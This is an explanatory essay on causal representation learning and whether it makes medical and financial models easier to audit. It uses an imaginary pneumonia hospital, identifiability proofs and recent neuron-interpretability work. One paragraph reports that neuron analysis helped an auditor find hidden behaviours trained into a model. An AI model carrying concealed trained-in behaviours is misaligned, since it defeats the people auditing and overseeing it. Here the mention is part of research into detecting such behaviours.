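# Causal representation learning and model transparency: the promise, and the risk of misread causes in healthcare and finance

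## Causes, correlations and learned representations

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to have models describe data using variables that correspond to real causes. An ordinary neural network converts a chest X-ray or a loan application into a long list of internal numbers and uses them to make a prediction. Nobody chooses what these numbers mean, and they can encode any pattern that helps the prediction. Researchers in this field add requirements to the training so that the numbers correspond to what produced the data, such as how far an infection has spread, and not to which scanner took the X-ray. Many also expect the resulting models to be easier to inspect.

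An imaginary hospital that treats pneumonia can illustrate most of the ideas needed to judge that hope. The hospital has a model that predicts which patients will die, and its doctors can give or withhold a drug.

### Association and causation

Two variables are associated if knowing one helps you guess the other. One causes the other if changing it would change the other. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, use bookshelves to illustrate the difference. Even if large studies repeatedly found less gum disease among people who own more bookshelves, buying one wouldn't prevent the disease. The association would exist because richer and better-educated people own more books and also see the dentist more. The bookshelf is a proxy, a recorded variable that stands in for the one that affects the outcome.

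The hospital can make the same mistake with its drug. Suppose it has 100 severely ill patients and 100 mildly ill ones, and doctors give the drug to 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones. Among severe cases, 40% die with the drug and 50% without it. Among mild cases, the figures are 5% and 10%. The drug helps both groups, yet overall 33 of the 100 treated patients die, compared with 18 of the 100 untreated. Anyone who looks only at the drug and the deaths will conclude that the drug kills people, and will have misread a causal relationship by mistaking an association for the true cause.

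Severity is the **confounder** here, a common cause of treatment and death. In a causal diagram, one arrow runs from severity to the drug and another from severity to death. The misleading part of the association between the drug and death comes from this path through severity. Comparing only patients with the same severity removes it.

A **collider** is a common effect of two variables, so both arrows point into it. Suppose that patients enter intensive care because of a severe infection or a weak heart, and that the two are unrelated in the general population. The diagram is severe infection → intensive care ← weak heart. A patient in intensive care with only a mild infection probably has a weak heart, because the infection alone would not explain the admission. An analyst who studies only intensive-care records will therefore find severe infections associated with healthy hearts, and may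 suspect that infections protect the heart.

This makes it bad advice to adjust for everything in the record. *Big Data, Data Science, and Causal Inference*, a primer for clinicians, gives the example of low birth weight, which maternal smoking and structural anomalies in the baby can both cause. In its simplified diagram, smoking has no effect on infant death. An ordinary predictor that adjusts for birth weight will still link smoking to infant death, and people make an error when they interpret that link as causal.

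A **mediator** is the middle variable in a causal chain, such as bacterial count in drug → bacterial count → death. If the drug works only by killing bacteria, and an analyst compares treated and untreated patients with the same bacterial count, the drug will seem to do nothing because the comparison blocks the route by which it works.

Data alone often can't tell you which causal diagram is correct. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) notes that the number of storks predicts human birth rates in Europe reasonably well. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both. Without further assumptions, observations of storks and births fit all three explanations equally well.

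### Structural causal models

A diagram shows which variables affect which, but not how. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, with its direct causes and a noise term as inputs. For the hospital:

Severity := U₁  
Drug := f(Severity, U₂)  
Death := g(Severity, Drug, U₃)

The U terms are independent noise and cover everything the model leaves unexplained. The sign ":=" means the right side produces the left side, not the other way round.

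An **intervention** replaces one of these equations. To find out what happens if every patient gets the drug, we replace the second line with "Drug := yes" and leave the other two alone. Statisticians write this as do(Drug = yes). With the figures above, 45 of the 200 patients die if everyone gets the drug (22.5%) and 60 die if nobody does (30%). The raw records gave 33% and 18%, but those rates describe only the patients who happened to get the drug and those who happened not to, respectively.

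A **counterfactual** concerns a single case, such as whether a severely ill woman who died without the drug would have lived if she had taken it. To answer this, we infer her noise terms from what happened to her, set her drug equation to "yes", and recompute her outcome with the same noise.

Answering a counterfactual question takes more knowledge than predicting the effect of an intervention. Suppose that of 100 severe cases, 50 would die without a drug and 40 would die with it. The drug might save 10 of the 50 and harm nobody, or it might save 30 of them and kill 20 patients who would otherwise have lived. Even a perfect randomized trial could not distinguish these two cases, because the death rates are the same. Yet the chance that the drug would have saved a patient who died without it is 20% in the first case and 60% in the second. Schölkopf and colleagues explain that, for this reason,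 a causal graph with its probabilities is enough to compute the effects of interventions, but counterfactuals also require the structural equations.

### Predicting deaths and choosing treatments

The hospital's death model estimates a patient's risk on the assumption that doctors will go on treating people as they always have. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) shows how that assumption can hurt patients even when the predictions are right. Its example is a model that predicts survival in advanced lung cancer from how fast the tumour was growing before treatment. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with faster-growing tumours. A doctor sees the short forecast and decides that palliative radiotherapy isn't worthwhile. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the doctor has withheld it from the patients who would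 have gained most.

Those patients now die sooner, as the model predicted, so checking its accuracy after deployment reveals no problem. The mistake was to read an ordinary predictive model causally. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* formally describes a set of models that cause harm in this way. It also proves that if a model's predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after deployment, the model was useless for decisions, because using it did not change the distribution of the data.

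Users of a risk model may try to estimate a treatment's effect by entering the patient's details as they would be after treatment and checking whether the predicted risk falls. *Making predictions under interventions*, a case study from primary care in New Zealand, describes this practice as widespread but unlikely to give accurate estimates. It could be disastrous in the imaginary hospital, where a model trained only on drug use and deaths would raise a patient's predicted risk from 18% to 33% when someone ticked the "drug" box.

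Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to the claim that non-causal models are futile at best and harmful at worst. They reply that such models are meant to estimate a person's risk, not to show what would happen if someone changed a risk factor. This seems right where a good forecast is enough, as when ward staff decide whom to check on overnight. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, a clinical review, makes a similar distinction: predicted risk can guide monitoring, but a high risk does not establish that a given therapy will help.

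To choose a treatment, the hospital needs to estimate a particular patient's outcome if doctors give that treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this prediction under intervention. Making this estimate from ordinary records requires data on every confounder, meaning every variable that affects both the doctor's choice and the outcome. Randomized trials avoid this problem because they assign treatments at random, but a single trial is usually too small to cover many patient characteristics.

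### What a neural network's representation is

So far every variable has had a name. The hospital might also use a neural network that estimates the risk of death from a chest X-ray. The network takes in the image as a grid of pixel values, each layer does arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before, and the last layer outputs the risk. The numbers computed between the input and the output are the representation.

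Training rewards the network for accurate output and usually for little else. That does not require the network to represent "severity" as a single, separate number. It can spread severity over hundreds of numbers, or mix it with the type of scanner if sicker patients tend to get the portable one. A deeper difficulty, which Moran and Aragam (2026) point out in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, is that models with completely different internals can fit the same data equally well. Similarly, a town map can give every address by its distance north and east. Tilting both axes by 30 degrees loses no information, but neither number then measures distance north. Identifiability is the question of whether the data can rule out the tilted version.

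Recent work has weakened the usual view that learned representations are unreadable, at least for language models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list three observations behind that view: a single neuron (one of the network's internal units) fires on unrelated inputs, the coding of a concept seems to change between layers, and facts seem to be spread across many neurons. When they examined what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them, they found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied one open model and report that most of its neurons have a single or dominant role. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate it from random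 text with 95% accuracy. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in another open model have one main role, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

Within weeks, inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions nearly intact. In the Gemma 3 family, the count rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if each neuron is readable, interpreting that many would take a lot of work. A readable neuron also needn't represent a cause. A neuron that fired on every portable-scanner image would be easy to describe, but a hospital that took it for a sign of severity would be mistaking a correlation for a cause, as in the bookshelf example.

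### Where the field came from

Causal methods can be applied only after someone has specified the variables. Schölkopf and colleagues made this their central criticism in 2021, arguing that most work on causality takes the causal variables as given, although real observations rarely come in that form. In a video of a finger pushing a cube off a table, for example, a great many pixels change, but only the positions of the finger and the cube change in the causal description, and no single pixel is a cause of the fall. Raw hospital records have a similar problem, since billing codes and timestamps record what staff did and wrote down, which reflects the disease only indirectly.

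They proposed learning the variables too. They write the observation as X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ), where the S terms are the causal variables and G is an unknown nonlinear function that mixes them into pixels. The learner receives only X and must recover the S terms and the causal relations between them. The idea has roots in factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few latent variables (unrecorded quantities that help generate the data). Moran and Aragam credit Silva and colleagues with first setting out, in 2006, the version in which both the latent variables and their causal structure are unknown. That early work covered only linear relationships, whereas the newer field uses deep networks.

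### Three kinds of work under one name

Researchers now use "causal representation learning" for at least three different projects, and it is easy to credit one with the promises of another.

Schölkopf and colleagues described the project of recovering latent causes. In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, Ng and Xie (2026) prove that a learner can recover the whole causal graph, and the latent variables up to minor ambiguities, if the causal mechanisms change enough from one environment to the next. An environment is a setting, such as one hospital or one year, in which the data arose under the same conditions. In medicine, a model learned this way could have one number for the spread of infection, another for fluid in the lungs, and an arrow between them if one causes the other in the patient.

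**Learning invariant features** aims at predictions that remain accurate when the environment changes, by finding features whose relation to the outcome stays the same. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of altitude and temperature at weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have different mixes of high and low stations, so their overall data differ, but altitude should affect temperature in nearly the same way in both. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of systems that learn by trial and error, describes a causal representation learning procedure that trains a model across several environments and penalizes any representation whose relation to the prediction target varies between them. If this succeeds, a hospital's model for predicting death should still work at the hospital across town, but the method doesn't establish what any single number in the representation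 means. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), which measures how causal mechanisms differ across environments, defines a representation as any measurable function from the inputs to a latent space, and a stable blend of three causes would satisfy that definition.

Balancing treated and untreated patients helps estimate treatment effects. In *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025), one network predicts a patient's next treatment from the representation, while training adjusts the representation to make that prediction fail. Another network predicts the patient's outcome from the representation, which keeps the useful information in it. *CAETC* (2026) does much the same by pushing the treatment prediction towards maximum uncertainty. If this works, treated and untreated patients look alike in the representation, and differences in their outcomes depend more on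 the drug and less on who got it. Estimates of what each treatment would do should then be less biased. Balancing can't correct for a confounder that has left no trace in the record, and it gives no reason to expect that people will be able to interpret the numbers in the representation.

These approaches overlap. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, write the training goal as an ordinary task loss plus a weighted penalty for breaking a causal constraint, and they list invariance across environments as one of the constraints for recovering latent causes. Two projects may therefore share a technique but make different claims. More generally, *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that existing training objectives may produce causal representations, but calling them causal requires an explicit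 choice of interpretation and extra assumptions.

### Transparency

A model is transparent to the extent that a person can say what a part of it stands for, predict what changing that part will do, and check both. This definition is stricter and more useful for auditing than the common use of "transparent", which covers anything from published code to a heat map.

Passing one check does not mean passing the other. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual to a model's internals. If an analyst can read severity off the hospital network's tenth layer with high accuracy, that shows an association. The network may still not use the information, because an earlier layer might drive both the tenth layer's values and the prediction. To find out, the analyst has to intervene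 by changing those values and checking whether the predicted risk changes. Joshi and colleagues cite cases from language models in which a concept was easy to read off but changing its representation did not reliably change behaviour. They consider counterfactual claims, about what a model would have done on a particular input if something had been changed, largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

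All of these tests concern causes inside the model. A network could have one number for severity and another for the drug, and predict a higher risk whenever someone increased either number. An auditor could confirm this, and the network would still be wrong about the drug's effect, because it learned from records in which the sickest patients got the drug.

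## The argument that causal representations make models easier to interpret and audit

If a model's internal numbers represented real causes, anyone inspecting it could read them as claims about patients or borrowers and check those claims against what doctors and lenders already know. Advocates of causal representation learning agree that this is appealing, but they differ widely in how much they promise.

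Moran and Aragam are fairly careful. They describe building interpretable networks "from the ground up" as the field's goal, and report a wide belief that causal models are easier to interpret. In an ideal model of images, they write, changing the number for style would change a picture's style but not its content. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML*, go much further and say that explainability "comes pre-packaged" with the causal framework. In *Position*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) call causal models inherently explainable, and in the subtitle they present causality as "the solution" to conflicts between goals such as fairness, privacy and accuracy.

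The World Economic Forum published a popular version of this argument in 2023. *What is 'Causal AI' and why will it become increasingly important?* describes causal models as "inherently explainable" and easy to assess for bias. It recommends them for simulating treatments, explaining market volatility and deciding whether to approve a loan, but offers no measurements. The article carries a note that the views are the author's alone. The author is probably Darko Matovski, because his World Economic Forum page lists an article with a closely matching summary. Albergotti (2023), in *The next artificial intelligence frontier*, identifies Matovski as chief executive of causaLens, a causal AI company, so if he wrote the article, he had a commercial interest in its claims.

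Put together from these works and from Schölkopf and colleagues, the argument has four premises:

1. Explanations that people add after training may not match what the model computes.
2. Causal mechanisms are separate modules, so an auditor can inspect and change each one alone.
3. Small changes in the world alter few mechanisms, so an auditor can trace a failure to one part.
4. A causal model answers "what if" questions, which are the ones an auditor asks.

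### Explanations added after training

A common way to explain an image model's prediction is to highlight the pixels that most influenced it. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a red sports car that a model labels "positive". The highlighted pixels cover the car but don't show whether the model responded to a car, to the colour red or to sportiness, so nobody can tell from them how it would label a red lorry.

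Moran and Aragam prefer models whose internal workings are open to inspection from the start, citing two serious problems with explanations produced afterwards. Rudin argued in 2019 that such explanations may not accurately reflect what the original model computes. Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that many explanation methods do no better than random guessing for inferring a model's behaviour.

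The premise is true as long as it keeps the words "may" and "many", but it is only an argument against one alternative and doesn't show that causal representations do any better. An unfaithful explanation can be fixed by making the prediction depend only on the things that appear in the explanation. Concept bottleneck models do this by computing a few named concepts from the image, then computing the prediction from those concepts alone, often as a weighted sum. The explanation lists each concept's value and weight, which are what the last step used. The concepts don't have to be causes for this to work. The network that turns pixels into concepts is still as opaque as before, and a network that turns pixels into causal variables would be too.

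Some methods applied after training deserve less suspicion than others. Binkyte and colleagues themselves recommend changing a finished model's internal components and observing how its output changes, even if it was trained without causal constraints.

### Separate mechanisms

Schölkopf and colleagues explain the idea of separate mechanisms with their weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Write A for a station's altitude and T for its average temperature. The joint distribution of the two can be split in either direction:

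P(A, T) = P(A) × P(T | A)  
P(A, T) = P(T) × P(A | T)

Both are correct as arithmetic, but only the first follows the causal direction, from altitude to temperature. To see why this matters, suppose half the stations in one country are at high altitude, compared with a fifth in another. In both countries, 90% of high stations and 10% of low ones are cold. In the causal version, only P(A) differs between the countries, because altitude affects temperature the same way in both. In the reversed version, both terms differ. The share of cold stations falls from 50% to 26%, and the chance that a cold station is a high one falls from 90% to 69%.

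A variable's mechanism is its distribution given its direct causes. The **independent causal mechanisms principle** holds that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, and that knowing one gives no information about another. The variables themselves can still be closely related, as altitude and temperature are. Schölkopf and colleagues trace early forms of the idea to Haavelmo's work in economics and to Herbert Simon, who held that the true causal order is the one that remains the same under the right sort of intervention.

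A model with this structure would be much easier to audit. In the imaginary pneumonia hospital, an auditor could examine how the drug affects the risk of death without knowing how doctors prescribe it. If the hospital changed its prescribing policy, someone could replace only that part of the model.

The assumption that mechanisms change independently holds less clearly for hospitals and banks than for weather. Air temperature doesn't respond to where people build weather stations, but doctors do respond to results. If bacteria became resistant to a drug, doctors would prescribe it less, so a change in one mechanism would change another. A modeller could fix this by adding a variable for what doctors know about resistance, but only if someone thought of it. Schölkopf and colleagues defend a similar assumption in human vision, that an object's shape is independent of where the viewer stands,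 on the ground that it usually holds. An accidental viewpoint that breaks this assumption can produce an optical illusion.

The argument also requires the model to have the same modules as the world, and it relies on proofs about when a learner can recover those modules. Even correct variables may not be enough. Marconato and colleagues describe a piece of metal whose colour depends on its temperature. Suppose a model has one number that correctly tracks the temperature and another that correctly tracks the colour, with no link between them. An auditor who inspected either number would find nothing wrong. But if the auditor raised the temperature number inside the model, the colour number would not change, whereas real metal would begin to glow when heated.

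### Tracing a failure to one part

When data change between settings, at least one mechanism must have changed. Schölkopf and colleagues' **sparse mechanism shift hypothesis** is that a small change in the data usually comes from a few mechanisms rather than all of them. The weather station example fits this hypothesis because moving to the other country altered one factor in the causal version and both in the reversed one.

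The hospital example shows how this could help an audit. Suppose the doctors stop giving the drug mostly to severe cases and start deciding by coin toss. Patients are as ill as before, and the drug works equally well, but the death rate falls from 33% to 22.5% among treated patients and rises from 18% to 30% among untreated patients. A predictor trained only on treatment and outcome is now wrong for both groups, and someone might mistakenly conclude that the manufacturer had improved the drug. A causal model would separate how ill patients are, who gets the drug, and who dies given severity and treatment, and only the part describing who gets the drug would have changed.

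The hypothesis is hedged with "small" and "usually", and an auditor needs to take both words seriously. Moving a model to another hospital is rarely a small change, since the patients, scanners, prescribing and record-keeping may all differ. Binkyte and colleagues simulate this difficulty for a model that predicts whether a discharged patient will return within 30 days. In their simulation, real policy differences between hospitals change how many patients return, and local habits of logging or imaging leave artefacts in the data. A move to a new hospital therefore changes both at once, and an auditor has to distinguish differences in care from differences in how the data were recorded.

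They also used this simulation to compare ways of building the predictor. In their diagram, age affects both laboratory results, which are a legitimate basis for prediction, and insurance type, which they treat as an unfair proxy for age. The causal model received the correct diagram and dropped every variable that the diagram marked as inadmissible or non-causal. It scored best on fairness, privacy and explainability.

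The explainability score is weak evidence, though. It measures the share of the prediction's variance that comes from causally justified features, so a model restricted to those features scores highest by definition, as Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody asked doctors to look for faults in the models. On data from a hospital held out of training, a method that had only partial causal knowledge but learned from many hospitals did better than the method with the full causal diagram.

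This was also a causal model built on given variables, with no learned representation. That matters because Binkyte and colleagues distinguish *explicit* causal models, in which someone writes down the graph, from *implicit* methods, which encourage causal behaviour through varied data or training penalties. They say explicit models let people trace violations to particular variables or pathways, and concede that implicit methods give weaker guarantees. If every training environment shares the same confounding, implicit methods can settle on a correlation that is stable but spurious. Binkyte and colleagues name representation learning among the indirect routes that large models rely on. Their strongest auditing claim therefore applies to models whose graph people supply, and extends to graphs learned from raw images or records only if the learning succeeds.

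### "What if" questions

Schölkopf and colleagues give two "what if" questions about heart failure. The interventional question is how a patient's risk would change if a doctor persuaded the patient to exercise. The counterfactual question is whether the patient would have avoided heart failure by starting to exercise a year earlier.

In 2025, Binkyte and colleagues recommended auditing models with counterfactual explanations, which show how a prediction changes when some features of a case are changed and the others are kept constant. An auditor could use them to find out why a model treats one group worse than another.

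An auditor can test how any predictor, however opaque, responds to a changed input without using a causal model. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant who earns 30,000 a year. The auditor can change the income to 40,000, leave everything else alone and run the model again. This correctly shows what the model would have done with a different form, but not what would happen if the applicant took a second job. A second job would raise income, but it might also affect savings, spending and the length of time in the main job, and the bank would see all of these on the next application. Predicting those other changes requires a causal model.

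The premise is true of questions about people's lives but mostly unnecessary for questions about the model's behaviour. Much of an auditor's work involves neither kind of question. For instance, checking error rates by group requires only predictions and outcomes.

Schölkopf and colleagues are themselves cautious about what a causal model provides. In a table comparing types of model, they put question marks for structural causal models under "obtain physical insight" and "learn from data". Causal representation learning is meant to make it possible to learn such models from data, and its advocates now promise something close to physical insight.

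### Causes without names

Marconato and colleagues point out that even if a learner recovers the true causes, people may not understand them. An apple looks ripe because of biological processes that most people couldn't describe. They would say that it's red, but on this account redness doesn't cause the apple's appearance. A colour-blind observer can't distinguish some of the wavelengths that cause an image. Readers also have different vocabularies. A doctor may need the term "intraepithelial", which may mean nothing to the patient.

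Their framework has three sets of variables. G contains the causes behind the data, M contains the model's internal numbers, and H contains the concepts a particular person has names for. Causal representation learning is meant to match M to G, but this person can follow an explanation only if M matches H, which may be nothing like G.

A representation can separate causes and still be hard to interpret. Researchers call a representation disentangled if each number in it carries information about at most one cause. For example, a number might depend only on the severity of an illness but code mild, moderate, severe and critical as 3, 1, 4 and 2. That number meets the definition, but a doctor who saw it rise from 1 to 3 would not know that the patient was recovering.

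Marconato and colleagues propose a stricter requirement, which they call alignment and explain through a game of name transfer. Give the doctor a set of knobs, one for each concept she can name, and a display of the model's numbers. She turns the severity knob. If a number responds to that knob and to no other, and always moves in the same direction, she can safely call it "severity". In symbols:

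Mⱼ = μⱼ(H₍π(j)₎, Nⱼ)

Here π(j) picks out the single human concept on which the model's j-th number depends, and Nⱼ is independent noise. The function μⱼ must, on average, either always rise or always fall as the concept increases. This is the simplest case, in which a person can change each number without changing the others. In more complicated cases, a block of numbers can match a block of related concepts, as when a model stores a position as an angle and a distance.

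Alignment would also prevent **concept leakage**, in which a number with one label carries information about something else. In one experiment, a network learned to report the shape and size of simple figures that always sat in the centre of the image. When the figures moved towards the corners, its shape and size numbers predicted, better than chance, which of two corners a figure was nearer. A hospital model's "severity" number could similarly carry information about the type of scanner, and comparing it with doctors' severity ratings might not reveal this.

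The remedy takes a lot of work because people have to label examples with their own concepts. Crowd workers can't do that for medical diagnosis, and labels from a language model may mix several meanings. Marconato and colleagues suggest training on generic labels first and then adjusting the model with a few labels from its intended user. If the model is already aligned, the number of examples needed to match its numbers to a person's concepts grows in proportion to the number of concepts. If it isn't, 20 yes-or-no concepts could take up to 2²⁰ examples, or over a million. Success is also hard to measure. In 2023 they found no metric suited to concepts that affect one another, as most concepts in medicine and finance do.

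The objection matters more for some uses than for others. Biologists can study an unfamiliar factor and name it later; Marconato and colleagues remark that a whole science had to develop to describe what goes on in an apple tree. A bank that must explain a refusal next week can't wait that long. The remedy also has a drawback that they don't dwell on, since matching a model to people's concepts may make it less faithful to causes. A model that judged apples by redness would be easy to read, but painting an apple red wouldn't make it any better. Causal Concept Graph Models, which join named concepts with causal arrows, are designed to be both easy to read and faithful to causes.

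### Simple models and readable neurons

A model that uses only variables people have already recorded and named largely avoids the naming problem. A sparse linear model multiplies a handful of such variables by weights and adds up the results, while a rule-based model applies a short list of if-then rules. A doctor can recompute the prediction by hand, so the computation is itself the explanation. Moran and Aragam use Rudin's criticism of explanations produced after the fact in their own case, but Rudin favours these simpler models. The title of her 2019 paper calls for using interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes when the stakes are high. For loan applications and hospital records that already come as tables, this seems to be the alternative that causal representation learning has to improve on.

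Simple models do badly with X-rays, because a weight on a single pixel means very little. They also don't protect against confounding. A one-variable model fitted to the imaginary hospital's records would have a readable weight that made the drug look deadly. The mistake would be to interpret an ordinary predictor causally, and the predictor's simplicity might encourage that mistake.

The other alternative to causal representations is to keep the ordinary network and interpret its individual neurons. Until recently this looked unpromising. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding, and gave the example of one in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that break the first network's activity into more interpretable features.

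Several groups challenged that view in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and used neurons to locate the circuits that cause particular outputs. In an essay, Cammarata re-examined Inception v1 and attributed its tangled appearance to flaws in the architecture and to weak tools. Ordinary design improvements raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99–100%, without changing the network's size or training data. This is a striking result for an image network, though Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

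Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, give an example of how earlier researchers could have been misled. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems incoherent when judged by what activates it, but it contributes "John" to the output both times, for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent related concepts.

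*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests the method on practical tasks. It reports that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search does, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model. This demonstrates auditing more directly than the readmission simulation does, because the model contained hidden behaviours for the auditor to find.

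inneratom-ai notes that the sparsity figures of Tigges and colleagues come from a single model, which uses only a few of each layer's sub-networks for any given token. The chosen sub-networks have 4,096 neurons in total per layer, and keeping only the strongest 320 raised the prediction error by 2.9%. With the same increase in error allowed, the Gemma 3 models needed between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons for each token. All of these are general language and image models, so a hospital's X-ray network or a lender's risk model may be harder or easier to read. Still, the findings weaken the argument that ordinary networks should be replaced because nobody can understand them.

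Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to break models down fully into interpretable components, but now gives that goal lower priority and concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. The team still studies models' internals, but increasingly to catch or explain particular kinds of unwanted behaviour.

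## When the data can fix the meaning of a learned variable

Suppose the imaginary hospital trains a network on its chest X-rays, and one of the network's internal numbers tends to be high when an infection is widespread. An auditor can't safely call that number "infection" if very different numbers would have fitted the same X-rays equally well. A representation is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible answer, apart from harmless changes.

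Researchers have to define which changes are harmless. Write Z* for the true latent variables and Z for the learned ones. Li and colleagues give the usual target as

Zⱼ = ψⱼ(Z*₍π(j)₎) for every j

where π relabels the variables and each ψⱼ is an invertible function of one variable. Each learned number then depends on exactly one true cause. The learner may list the causes in any order and measure them on any scale, including an upside-down one.

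If the hospital retrained its network, the scale of the "infection" variable could be stretched or reversed, and a rule such as "call a doctor above 0.7" would no longer work. Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026) conclude in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* that particular values of a continuous latent variable have no stable meaning, even in an identifiable model.

A weaker definition sorts the causes into blocks and asks only that the learner keep the blocks apart:

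Z₍Bₖ₎ = Ψₖ(Z*₍Bπ(k)₎) for every block k

Causes within a block may still be mixed together. If infection and fluid in the lungs form one block and scanner settings form another, an auditor can check whether a prediction depends on the scanner, but can't tell which number represents the infection. Li and colleagues say this version is often more realistic, and it would be enough for a scanner audit.

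Neither definition covers the causal relationships between the latent variables. Moran and Aragam point out that recovering the latent variables does not solve the separate problem of recovering their causal graph, or vice versa. For example, a hospital could measure infection and fluid perfectly and still not know which one causes the other.

### Two causes and a rotation

Let z₁ be how far the infection has spread and z₂ the scanner's exposure setting. Suppose the two are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

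w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2  
w₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Both new variables are normal, with variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which for jointly normal variables means they are independent. The pair (w₁, w₂) therefore has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂).

If a function f turns z₁ and z₂ into an X-ray, another function produces the same X-ray from w₁ and w₂ by undoing the rotation first:

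g(w₁, w₂) = f((w₁ + w₂)/√2, (w₁ − w₂)/√2)

The two models generate the same images equally often, so no number of additional X-rays would help anyone choose between them, even though w₁ and w₂ each mix infection with exposure.

Suppose the network has learned the rotated pair, and an auditor labels w₁ "infection" and w₂ "scanner". The first label would pass a casual check, because w₁ has a correlation of 0.71 with the true infection. But w₁ is 1.41 both for a patient with a severe infection and an average exposure (z₁ = 2, z₂ = 0) and for a patient with an average infection and a high exposure (z₁ = 0, z₂ = 2).

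A risk score that depends only on the true infection equals 0.71w₁ + 0.71w₂, so the auditor would report that it relies on the scanner as much as on the infection. A score that uses only w₁ would pass the audit, although half its variance comes from the scanner. Both errors come from interpreting a learned representation causally before anyone had shown it to be unique.

### Why more images don't help

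This problem extends beyond normal distributions, which are unusually symmetrical. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that it arises for any two or more independent continuous latent variables if the learner places no limits on the function that produces the images. Infinitely many transformations keep the distribution of the variables the same while making every new variable depend on every old one. One can build such a transformation by stretching each variable until it is normal, rotating, and then undoing the stretching.

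A learner that sees only images can't distinguish the original variables from the transformed ones. A representation that separates the original variables must mix up the transformed ones, and either set could be the true one. The theorem covers independent causes, though Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent ones. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found no reliable way to pick out the good ones without the true labels.

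*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that the theorem holds even with unlimited data, but that it concerns arbitrary data sets, and real ones may have structure that leads a particular method to the right solution. This could happen at the hospital too, but the auditor could not tell from the images whether it had.

### Assumptions that rule out the rotation

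The known remedies add an assumption that holds for the true variables but not for the rotated ones. In Moran and Aragam's terms, a transformation is a problem only if the assumptions still allow both the transformed variables and the function that turns them into data.

**Non-Gaussian factors** are the simplest case. Suppose infection and exposure are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so a plot of the patients fills a square. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond. The new coordinates, w₁ and w₂, are no longer independent, because w₂ must be 0 when w₁ is at its maximum. Only the original axes give independent coordinates. If the data are a linear mixture of independent, non-Gaussian causes, an analyst can recover the mixture up to the order and scale of the causes.

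A bank can easily check whether its data are normally distributed, and incomes usually aren't. Independence is harder to defend, since a borrower's income affects their debts. The result also assumes linear mixing, which makes it a poor fit for X-rays. Locatello and colleagues' theorem applies again once the mixing can take any form.

**Anchor features** are measurements that depend on only one cause. If the causes were rotated, each anchor would depend on two of them, which would break this rule. Under some further assumptions, an analyst can infer from the covariances which measurements are anchors. In a hospital's tables, a bacterial culture might be an anchor for infection. No pixel in the hospital's X-rays can be an anchor for infection, because every pixel also depends on the exposure.

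The hospital could partly test this assumption. In a linear model, two anchors for the same cause must have proportional covariances with all the other measurements. If they don't, the assumption is false. Proportional covariances are only weak evidence for it, though, since two measurements of the same blend of causes would have them too.

**Several environments** help when the causes vary differently in each. Suppose a second hospital sees a wider range of infections, so z₁ has variance 4 there while z₂ still has variance 1. The true causes are independent in both hospitals. The rotated ones are independent in the first but have a correlation of 0.6 in the second, so data from both hospitals rule out the rotated ones. **Time series** can work the same way, with different periods in place of different hospitals. A bank's account histories cover many years, so they should include plenty of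 different periods.

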